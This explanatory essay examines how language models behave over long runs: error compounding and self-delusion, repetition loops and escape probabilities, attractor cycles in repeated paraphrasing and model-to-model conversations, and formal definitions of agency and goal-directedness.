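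Other systems recover by changing the context. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model solving Sudoku puzzles can output a command to backtrack. The surrounding program then deletes the failed attempt from the context and inserts a short note on what went wrong. Deleting the attempt makes sense given the finding that wrong answers in the context make further wrong answers more likely. It also means that the process is no longer plain autoregressive sampling, because the text can get shorter.

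So a constant rate of independent, irreparable errors describes current models poorly, but no single recovery rate can replace it. The 0.2 is only an illustration. Miranda proposes fitting both kinds of chain to success rates at different lengths, but reports no data. Success rates alone may also not be enough to choose between them. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. LeCun's formula fits this result if GPT-5 makes about one error in 10,000 additions, but so does a model that makes errors more often and corrects itself. Telling these apart requires checking the rollout for errors and corrections.

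### Observing and acting

Error compounding affects only imperfect predictors, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes a problem that affects even perfect ones. The paper considers a model that learns from records of an expert who knows something the records leave out. The model then has to act without that knowledge.

One of their examples uses five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is good plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model learns from records of plays and payouts that don't identify the good machine. When the model starts to play, each machine has a 20% chance of being the good one. The sampler draws machine 3, which pays nothing.

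A loss should make it less likely that machine 3 is good. But in the records an expert made the plays, and an expert's choice of machine 3 is strong evidence in its favour. A model that predicts the next play from the record so far counts this evidence too:

| | Machine 3 is good | Another machine is good |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance that an expert would choose machine 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
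| Chance of no payout from machine 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of all three rows | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Product without the expert's choice | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Using all three rows, the probability that machine 3 is good is 0.03/0.09, or 33%, which is higher than before the loss. Without the expert's choice, it is 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. The 33% would be right if an expert had chosen machine 3, but the choice was a random draw that carried no information about the machines. The model's chance of playing machine 3 again rises from 20% to 27%, when it should fall to 14%. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In one of their simulated runs of twenty rounds, the model played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five rounds, although machine 1 was the good one.

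This doesn't contradict the result about perfect predictors. If the model also wrote the payouts, its records would look exactly like an expert's. The problem arises when the payouts come from a real machine, because those payouts don't depend on what an expert would have known. More data and a larger network don't help, because the model already predicts the records correctly.

The proposed remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what happens next. Ordinary conditioning, which is right for an observer, gives

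$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Statisticians write $do(a)$ for an action that someone sets from outside, whatever the hidden fact may be. The fact then had no influence on the choice, so the middle factor drops out:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

An actor can still learn from the result of an action, but not from having chosen that action. In the three simulated runs that used this rule, the model tried several machines and ended up mostly choosing the good one. With ordinary conditioning, two of three runs settled on a bad machine. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the two methods differ.

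Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to conversation. In their imagined example, a fast-food chatbot writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu. People who write such a sentence have usually seen the menu, so a predictor treats it as evidence about what the restaurant sells, even though it came from a random draw. The model makes the same predictions from the same context, whoever wrote it. Chat formats do label each speaker's turns, so the context can show which words are the model's. But the labels don't guarantee that the model will stop treating its own words as evidence, because it may have learned from the training text that speakers with that label know what they are talking about.

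The model therefore needs different training. Ortega and colleagues propose a scheme in which the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what he would have done, and the training penalizes the model for having given that choice a low probability. The model's own action stays in the record, so the model learns how much weight to give such actions. In DAgger, an expert also says what to do in situations the learner has reached, but the purpose is to cover unfamiliar situations. Here, the hidden fact makes the expert necessary even if every situation is familiar. Recordings alone generally can't replace the expert, because if the model chooses machine 3 where the recorded expert chose machine 1, the recording doesn't show what machine 3 would have paid. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, normally avoids the problem because it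 treats actions as choices from outside the model of the world.

Self-delusion matters most in practice when the context contains little information about the hidden fact and the model can't get more. Conditioning and intervening then give very different answers. If the chatbot's context includes the menu, nothing relevant is hidden, and the two give the same answer.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, past errors affected later ones, which may be a related case. A run of wrong sums is evidence that the writer is bad at arithmetic, so a good predictor continues with more wrong sums, much as it would keep a character in a story consistent. Their experiment doesn't test this interpretation. A person who notices three mistakes in her own arithmetic instead has a reason to be more careful.

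An agent has to distinguish what it did from what it learned, or it can't tell whether its actions are working. If the woman walking to the station guesses at a junction and turns left, her turn isn't evidence that the station is on the left, whereas a street sign would be. If she treated each guess as evidence, she would grow more certain with every wrong turn and see less reason to check the signs. Ortega and colleagues point to a similar separation in the brain, which sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory systems so that it can distinguish the body's own movements from outside events. Some researchers think this is why people can't tickle themselves.

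## What happens when a language model runs for a long time?

A language model's output becomes part of its input, so one mistake can make the next more likely. This feedback can also lead the model into a pattern it rarely leaves, such as repeating a sentence until the program stops. Researchers often call these patterns attractors. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and tend to stay in, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A system can have an attractor without having a goal, as a marble does when it settles at the bottom of a bowl.

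Papers on language models describe patterns in long runs at three levels. At the level of tokens, the text repeats word for word. At the level of sentence embeddings, successive passages stay close in meaning, even if no sentence recurs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. At the level of hidden states, the pattern is in the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes each token. A finding at one level may not hold at another, since two sentences can mean the same thing but share few words.

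### Repetition loops

At low temperatures, models often repeat a phrase or sentence until they reach the length limit. Holtzman and colleagues described this in 2019, and in 2022 Xu and colleagues found that a sentence becomes more likely each time it reappears in the context. Farid measured how hard these loops are to leave, using GPT-2 small (a base model from 2019) and Pythia-160M (an open research model). Each model continued 40 prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. While a text stays in its loop, the next context is known in advance, so Farid could use the model's stored outputs to calculate the exact probability of leaving the loop at any temperature.

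The calculation is short if only two tokens compete. Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose token A continues the loop and has the logit $z_A$, while token B leaves it and has a lower logit $z_B$. At temperature $\tau$ each token's probability is proportional to $e^{z/\tau}$, so with the gap $\Delta = z_A - z_B$ the probability of leaving is

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{z_B/\tau}}{e^{z_A/\tau} + e^{z_B/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/\tau}} \approx e^{-\Delta/\tau}.$$

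The approximation is good when the logit gap is several times the temperature. It has the same form as the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the height of an energy barrier divided by the temperature. The logit gap corresponds to the energy barrier.

The earlier example with tokens A and B follows this law. A followed A with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. The average unbroken run of A is therefore $1 + 9^{1/\tau}$ tokens, which gives the 10, 82 and 59,000 tokens found for temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

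A real loop has many steps and thousands of possible exits, but at low temperatures the smallest gap in the cycle mostly determines the chance of escape. Farid's proof relies only on the softmax, so the result holds for any model under plain temperature sampling, including large post-trained ones. The gap Farid inferred from escape probabilities typically differed from the measured gap by about 7% in GPT-2 and 6% in Pythia-160M. Both the inferred and measured gaps come from the same stored logits, so their agreement mainly tests the low-temperature approximation.

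The longer a loop runs, the harder it is to leave, because the gap grows. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in a loop's second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With a single competitor and a temperature of 0.5, these gaps would give escape probabilities of 33%, 0.9% and 0.07%.

### Can a loop hold forever?

Write $r_c$ for the probability of leaving during cycle $c$. The probability of never leaving is the product

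$$(1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)(1 - r_3)\cdots$$

If no $r_c$ equals 1, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots$ is finite. The sum can be infinite even if the escape probabilities shrink towards zero. For example, if $r_c = 1/(c+1)$, the chance of surviving $n$ cycles is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \dots \times \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$, which tends to zero. If $r_c = 1/(c+1)^2$, the sum is finite and the chance tends to 1/2, as in the earlier example of a token that repeats itself.

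Through the Arrhenius law, the question becomes how fast the gap grows:

| Gap as the cycles go by | Escape probability per cycle | Can the loop hold forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by a fixed amount each cycle | Falls exponentially | Yes, at any temperature |
| Grows like $\gamma \ln c$ | Falls like $c^{-\gamma/\tau}$ | Only at temperatures below $\gamma$ |
| Levels off | Levels off above zero | No |

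Farid proves all three cases and finds that the third describes most of the measured loops. A curve that levels off fitted best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops, with a typical final gap of 4.2, and for 26 of 37 Pythia-160M loops, with a typical final gap of 3.6. The hidden states also settle into a repeating cycle, after which the logits stop changing.

The measurements alone would leave some doubt, because another curve fits 15 GPT-2 loops better. But the transformers that Zekri and colleagues analysed always keep a small fixed chance of leaving a repetition, so every loop in them must eventually break at a temperature above zero. Under plain sampling, a repetition loop therefore lasts for a finite, though possibly enormous, time, and a run may end before the loop breaks. A typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and of surviving 1,024 cycles at 0.40.

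Samplers that discard unlikely tokens can remove every exit from a loop, as nucleus sampling did in the two-token example. Many programs try to prevent loops by subtracting a penalty from the logits of recently used tokens. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that a capped penalty only raises the probability at which a loop locks. If a loop locks once its next token reaches a probability of 0.9, a penalty of 2 raises that threshold to 0.985. A loop's tokens become more likely with each repetition, so they may pass the higher threshold too. A penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the repetition can exceed the gap in logits between the loop's next token and its alternatives, if the program looks back far enough to measure the repetition.

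Breaking a loop also doesn't guarantee good text. At a temperature of 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's freely sampled texts ended in a loop. When Farid's program raised the temperature each time it detected a loop, the share fell to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive by a looser measure. The repeated sentences stayed in the context and kept influencing the predictions. When the temperature was fixed, the best results came at 0.8, where 82% of texts passed rough tests for both repetition and incoherence. Fewer than 25% passed at either 0.6 or 0.9.

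These measurements come from a preprint by a single author, Farid, at the company Leo AI, who ran the experiments on an ordinary computer processor. The loop measurements covered only base models with at most a billion parameters. Across four Pythia models from 70 million to a billion parameters, the typical final gap rose from 3.0 to 4.8, so larger models were harder to get out of a loop. Farid leaves open whether this trend continues, and labels as conjecture the idea that prompts divide into basins, only some of which lead to loops.

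The one reasoning model that Farid tested, Qwen3-0.6B, failed differently. On 18 school mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.2, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. It never looped exactly, so a search for exact repeats would have missed this failure. At the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6, it reached the answer in 61% of attempts, compared with 28% at 0.2, though these percentages are rough because there were so few problems.

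### Cycles in repeated rewriting

A model can also loop through whole texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight post-trained models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds in total. Each round started from only the latest version, so the context held no record of earlier ones, unlike in a repetition loop, where the repeated text builds up in the context.

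Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between a sentence in which the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and one in which it "acts as a protection".

Wang and colleagues scored this with an edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one version into another, adjusted for length. The score is 1 minus the average distance between versions two rounds apart. It was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone isn't enough to establish a cycle. The better evidence of one is that versions two rounds apart were more alike than versions one round apart.

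Wang and colleagues say paraphrasing leads to a two-round cycle because it can be undone. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is usually true, so the model can return to the earlier wording. Over the rounds, each version also became easier to predict from the next one, until predicting backward was about as easy as predicting forward. Polishing, clarifying and making a text more formal also produced two-round cycles. So did translation, although alternating between two languages is part of that task. The cycle persisted when they switched at random among four prompts and when they alternated among four models. They suggest that different models tend to produce the same few wordings, which is plausible but remains a conjecture.

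The procedure made cycles more likely because each round sampled ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which is close to greedy decoding. A deterministic rule on a finite set of texts must eventually cycle, so the surprising part is how short the cycles were and how soon they appeared. The pattern reportedly persists at higher temperatures, though the paraphrases then differ more from each other. The models tested were fairly large and post-trained, with up to 72 billion parameters among the open ones, but all date from 2024 or earlier.

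Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, uses embeddings to study the same kind of process and distinguishes three regimes by how the versions cluster. A cluster is a stretch of rounds in which successive embeddings are similar and none is far from their average, apart from a few outliers. A loop converges if all versions from some round on stay in one cluster, oscillates if it keeps moving among a few clusters, and explores if no stable cluster forms.

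The same model's outputs converged when it was repeatedly asked to paraphrase the text but were exploratory when it was repeatedly asked to negate it, so the instruction can determine the regime. The oscillatory regime is defined, but no experiment produced an example of it.

Paraphrasing converges in Tacheny's experiment but cycles in Wang and colleagues' experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because two sentences that alternate in wording can have almost the same meaning, and their embeddings then fall into a single cluster. The same process can therefore cycle at the level of tokens while staying close to a fixed point at the level of embeddings.

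Tacheny calls the average of a cluster its attractor. This is a weaker use of the word than the one in dynamics, because staying near an average doesn't show that the text would return if it left. Testing that requires pushing the text away from the average and seeing whether it comes back.

### Pushing a loop out of its pattern

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small post-trained model from OpenAI. Kaplanski ran the model in loops of 30 steps and inserted a piece of text at some point. Kaplanski then sorted the embeddings into clusters and checked whether a run with the inserted text ended in the same cluster as a run from the same prompt without it.

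When the program kept adding outputs to a growing transcript, two undisturbed control runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, purely because of random sampling. Without these controls, an experimenter who found that 50% of disturbed runs ended in a different cluster could attribute all of these differences to the disturbance, when most of them might be sampling noise.

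Inserting about 40 tokens of text, written to look like a natural continuation, was enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from their controls. With longer insertions, this share levelled off at about 67%. The largest effect above the noise was 32 percentage points, with 400 tokens.

A run can also leave its cluster and come back, so Kaplanski separately counted the runs that left at the insertion and were still outside at the end. When the program kept only the last 12,000 characters in memory, inserting 400 tokens produced a lasting departure in about 36% of runs. When it kept everything, the share passed 50% at around 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. Under a stricter test, which required a run to end in the same cluster it had moved to, only about half of runs passed even with 1,500 inserted tokens.

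These results only partly fit the picture of a marble in a bowl. A flick pushes the marble once, whereas inserted text stays in the context and affects every later prediction until the program drops it. With the shorter memory, the program had usually dropped the inserted text before the final measurement, so a run may have returned because the disturbance was gone from its state, rather than because something pulled it back.

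The way the program updates the context can also make a run look more fragile than it is. In some of the loops, each output replaced the whole previous text, and nearly every disturbed run seemed to switch because the inserted text had become the new state. When the model received the insertion for one step but the insertion didn't become the state, only 12–32% of runs switched.

Short runs can also give misleading results. Under the stricter test, success fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, as if a harder push worked less well. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the drop shrank by 73%, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. Further tests used gpt-4.1-nano, another small model from the same company, so it isn't known whether larger models are harder to dislodge.

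### Chaos in written-out reasoning

Staying within a pattern is compatible with great sensitivity to detail. Two weather forecasts that start from almost the same data can disagree completely about the rain in three weeks, though both stay within what is normal for the season. Mathematicians call a deterministic system chaotic when small differences grow exponentially while the trajectories stay within bounds and never settle into a repeating cycle. A difference of initial size $d_0$ grows roughly as

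$$d(t) \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per step, a difference of one millionth reaches a size of 1 after about 138 steps.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using greedy decoding. They kept the prompt's wording fixed, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent its tokens inside the network, and compared the hidden states and texts of the runs.

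In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the difference between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Eventually that difference led the runs to choose different tokens. Their contexts then differed, and they separated quickly. An exponential curve describes such jumps poorly, so Jaca and colleagues couldn't estimate a reliable exponent and also measured the number of identical tokens before the first mismatch.

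They also limited how far back the network could look. With windows of intermediate length, the runs never separated, because the disturbed prompt dropped out of the window while the generated tokens were still identical, and from then on the network had the same input in both runs. With longer windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs eventually separated. This is good evidence that the disturbance reaches later tokens through attention, the part of the network that carries information from one position to another.

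Jaca and colleagues measured strong sensitivity, and their data suggest but don't establish chaos in the strict sense. A greedy model with a fixed window must eventually repeat itself, so it can at most look chaotic for a while. Farid lists the Lyapunov exponent of generated text as still unmeasured. The comparison of whole runs also used only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, although disturbances grew similarly from layer to layer in a second model, with 3.8 billion.

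At ordinary temperatures the question matters less, because random draws separate two runs anyway. When Jaca and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, the structure they had taken as a sign of chaos in the last layer broke down. People often choose greedy decoding because they want the same answer every time. But the changes Jaca and colleagues made were about as small as the rounding steps of the network's 16-bit arithmetic, so differences in rounding between two computers might be enough to change a long chain of reasoning.

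### Conversations between copies of a model

The best-known claim about an attractor in a large post-trained model comes from the system card for Claude 4, a report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. It describes conversations between two copies of Claude. Over 90% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

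The name describes a shared theme and style, so the claim is closer to one about embeddings than one about tokens. The evidence is that many conversations reach this theme and style, but it doesn't show whether a conversation would return to them after someone changed the subject. Kaplanski ran that sort of test on gpt-4o-mini.

One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than its partner did. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be nearly seven times as effusive after 20 replies. This could explain why the tone keeps getting warmer, but not why the topic becomes spiritual. The explanation is a conjecture, and Ko and Geiping describe the phenomenon as still poorly understood.

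In their own experiment, Ko and Geiping tested whether each model's conversations end in a characteristic place. They had two copies of a model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, then compared the embeddings of the replies after subtracting the average for each topic. The conversations started close together and moved apart into regions that differed by model. The pattern was the same when they gave both copies a neutral role and when they repeated some of the debates with different random draws.

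Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, but this turns out to say very little. The score is the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's endpoints. Write $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the two spreads, measured as average squared distances from each model's own centre, and $D$ for the distance between the centres. The score then equals

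$$\frac{W_A + W_B + D^2}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A},$$

which can never be below 1. Two models with exactly the same endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower than that. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence that the regions differ.

When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku changed little and shifted its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners. How a long conversation develops can therefore depend on which models are paired, which makes it harder to treat an attractor as a property of one model.

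In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of six models talk to each other for 60 messages, and several converged on the bliss state previously found in Claude Opus 4. Only one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was a Claude model, so the state can't be peculiar to Anthropic's training. The others included Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. The study didn't run this test on its two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

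After the conversations ended, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models harmful requests. The models responded safely more often than they did without a prior conversation, and most often after conversations that had reached the bliss state. So the state a conversation reaches may affect what a model does next, even on an unrelated task. It is less clear how much the bliss state itself contributes, since the models that reach it most readily might also refuse more harmful requests to begin with.

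## What would make a dynamical system an agent?

A ball released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, and the ball reaches it from almost any starting point, but the ball isn't trying to get there. If a low wall is in the way, the ball stops against it, even if a short detour uphill would take it to the bottom. So an agent must do more than end up in the same place from many starting points. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what else it must do. Their proposals are easiest to compare on three simple cases: the ball, a thermostat, and a language model stuck in a repetition loop.

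### Robust convergence

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a computer running a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still converges to about 1.414. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify either, because the cap keeps the water in but nothing would bring back a drop that was outside.

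The ball in the bowl and a growing tree both qualify as optimizing systems. Flint accepts this and treats goal-directed agents as a subset of these systems. Suppose we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. The system can now cope with many more disturbances, because the robot can lift the ball over a wall. A tiny change to the robot's memory would also make it take the ball somewhere else, whereas no tiny change to a ball on its own would alter where it ends up.

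A thermostat with its heater and room also qualifies, because the room warms up again after someone opens a window. A repetition loop qualifies at least weakly, because most of the starting texts Farid tried led to a fairly small set of repetitive ones. The essay *Defining optimization* classifies simple attractors as "boring optimization", because people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising in some way.

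*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that this definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Flint thinks the question often has no answer. A person needs a liver to earn money, but asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. If Flint is right, it may sometimes be a mistake to ask whether the agent is the network, the character or the larger system.

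### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked at how we explain a system rather than where it ends up. We take the physical stance when we predict what a system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict it.

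If we assume the ball wants to be at the bottom, we can predict where it will stop, but not how fast it will roll or how often it will overshoot. With physics we can predict all three. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes the thermostat as a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is at the opposite extreme from the ball. It only maps positions to moves, but a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. So a language model can't be ruled out as an agent just because it is a fixed function from contexts to probabilities.

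Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. One set of hypotheses describes the system as a device that reacts to its inputs, and another describes it as an agent that pursues one of several goals. Write $M_d$ and $M_g$ for the average probability that each set gives to the observed behaviour. If the two sets start out equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

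They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation had a log loss of 18.0 nats and the agent explanation 37.5. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) This makes the device explanation more than 250 million times as probable. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the losses were 18.2 and 11.3 nats, which favours the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. Another balloon, 36 steps away, was hard enough to reach that the agent explanation won even when the triangle took 66 steps to get there.

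Running in circles is much like a repetition loop. The rule "output the token from 22 places back" predicts a 22-token loop perfectly without reference to a goal. But whether the device explanation beats the agent explanation depends on which goals are considered. In this experiment, they were the four balloons. If we add "run in this circle" as a fifth goal, with one right move at every step, the agent explanation's loss falls to about 5 nats by the paper's formula, and it easily beats the device explanation. A more general version of the method can give less weight to goals with longer descriptions, which makes it harder for the agent explanation to win with a goal invented to fit the behaviour.

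### If actions had different effects

Kenton and colleagues object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does, which may be ideal by accident. A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit, however, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. So they define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) if its actions had different effects.

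In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will start trying to go left. An experimenter can therefore look for agents by changing how the world responds to actions, allowing time for learning, and checking whether the policy changes.

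The ball would keep rolling downhill whatever happened at the bottom. A repetition loop would also continue even if each repetition began deleting a file from someone's computer. If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in cold weather and make the room colder, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes after training.

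A language model's parameters are also fixed after training, but its context isn't. If the context explains that two commands have swapped their effects, the model may start using the other command. One could call this a new policy or the old policy with a new input. The paper counts humans as agents partly because they change what they do when told that their actions have new consequences. That seems a good reason to count a model's response to such an explanation towards its being an agent too.

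### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. The modeller chooses a decision and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The score measures how much better the decision can be predicted from this goal than by a uniform random guess. Real agents make mistakes, so the method doesn't assume that the system always chooses the best option. For each level of success, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level, then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the behaviour. The method is called maximum entropy goal-directedness because entropy is the measure of randomness.

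Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes the right way 90% of the time. There is no ice this time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. For a single decision, the most random policy at each level of success has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d')}},$$

where $U(d)$ is the expected utility of option $d$. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the better option becomes certain. Here the policy chooses the cheese with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2\beta})$, which equals 0.9 when $\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is

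$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 = -0.325.$$

This is $-H(0.9)$, where $H$ is the entropy of a choice between two options. A random guess gives $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.693$. The score is the difference:

$$\ln 2 - H(0.9) = 0.693 - 0.325 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

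A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases. If the decision can't affect the outcome, the score is zero. The maximum score for a decision with $k$ options is $\ln k$.

They also computed scores in a small grid world where wind could blow the agent towards a cliff. As expected, the score fell when they mixed more random moves into the policy. It also fell for perfect policies when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent did so deliberately. So a low score can mean that the evidence is weak, not that the system has no goal.

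### Goals that fit any behaviour

The two-token model from earlier, in which A follows A with probability 0.9, makes the same kind of choice as the mouse. If we allow "emit token A" as a goal, the model's choice after an A also scores 0.37. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the score to 0.63, and lowering it to zero raises the score to the maximum of 0.69, without any change to the network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a greedy model that repeats A forever scores ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, per token.

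This applies beyond loops. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if any utility function is allowed, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They conclude that scoring a language model on its own text would tell us little.

The solution is to define the goal over outcomes, leave out the actions themselves, and vary which action leads to the outcome. Suppose A and B operate two switches, and the context shows which of them opens a door. In half the trials it is A, and in the other half it is B. We can now compare a loop that always emits A with a model that picks the correct switch 90% of the time:

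| | How often it emits A | How often the door opens | Score for "emit A" | Score for "open the door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | 100% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Model that uses the context | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.37 |

We should apply the same test to the ball. It rolls towards the bottom whether we release it on the left or the right. If we treat its direction as a decision, it gets the maximum score of 0.69 for reaching the bottom. Suppose that in half the trials we block the direct path and open another path that starts uphill. The ball still rolls downhill every time, so it reaches the bottom in only half the trials and its score falls to zero. The woman walking to the station would still score highly if we closed her usual street, provided she knew of another.

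A thermostat would score zero if its heater were replaced with a cooler in half the trials. If we added a sensor that detects the cooler and a rule that reverses the switch, it would score 0.69 again. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish a system that works out how to reach an outcome from one with a rule for every case in the test. To tell them apart, we would need to test situations that the rules don't cover, or examine how the system works inside.

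### Choosing a frame

Each of these methods requires someone to make choices first, such as what counts as a decision and which goals to consider. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. In their view, whether a system meets each condition depends on a reference frame, meaning the choices an observer has already made.

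If a person holds a stick, we could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Similarly, we could treat a learning program's random number generator, or a language model's sampler, as part of the system or part of its environment. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes we put in our model, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge. We could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input, which is why the example of the swapped commands has two descriptions.

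Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but there is a right answer once we choose a frame, and some frames are more useful than others. They leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest predictive power as one possible criterion. By that criterion, "open the door" is a good goal to attribute to the second model, because we can use it to predict different tokens in different trials. Attributing the goal "emit A" to the loop doesn't help us predict anything beyond what we could from "it always emits A". The paper's argument is philosophical and includes no formal proof.

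### Must an agent maintain itself?

Some philosophers think a goal that an observer attributes to a system isn't enough, however well it predicts. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, model agency on living things and set three conditions:

- Individuality: the agent is a product of its own activity, as a bacterium is when it keeps rebuilding its own membrane.
- Normativity: the agent generates its own norms or goals. Things can go well or badly for a bacterium because it can die.
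- Interactional asymmetry: the agent is the origin and lasting source of its interaction with the environment.

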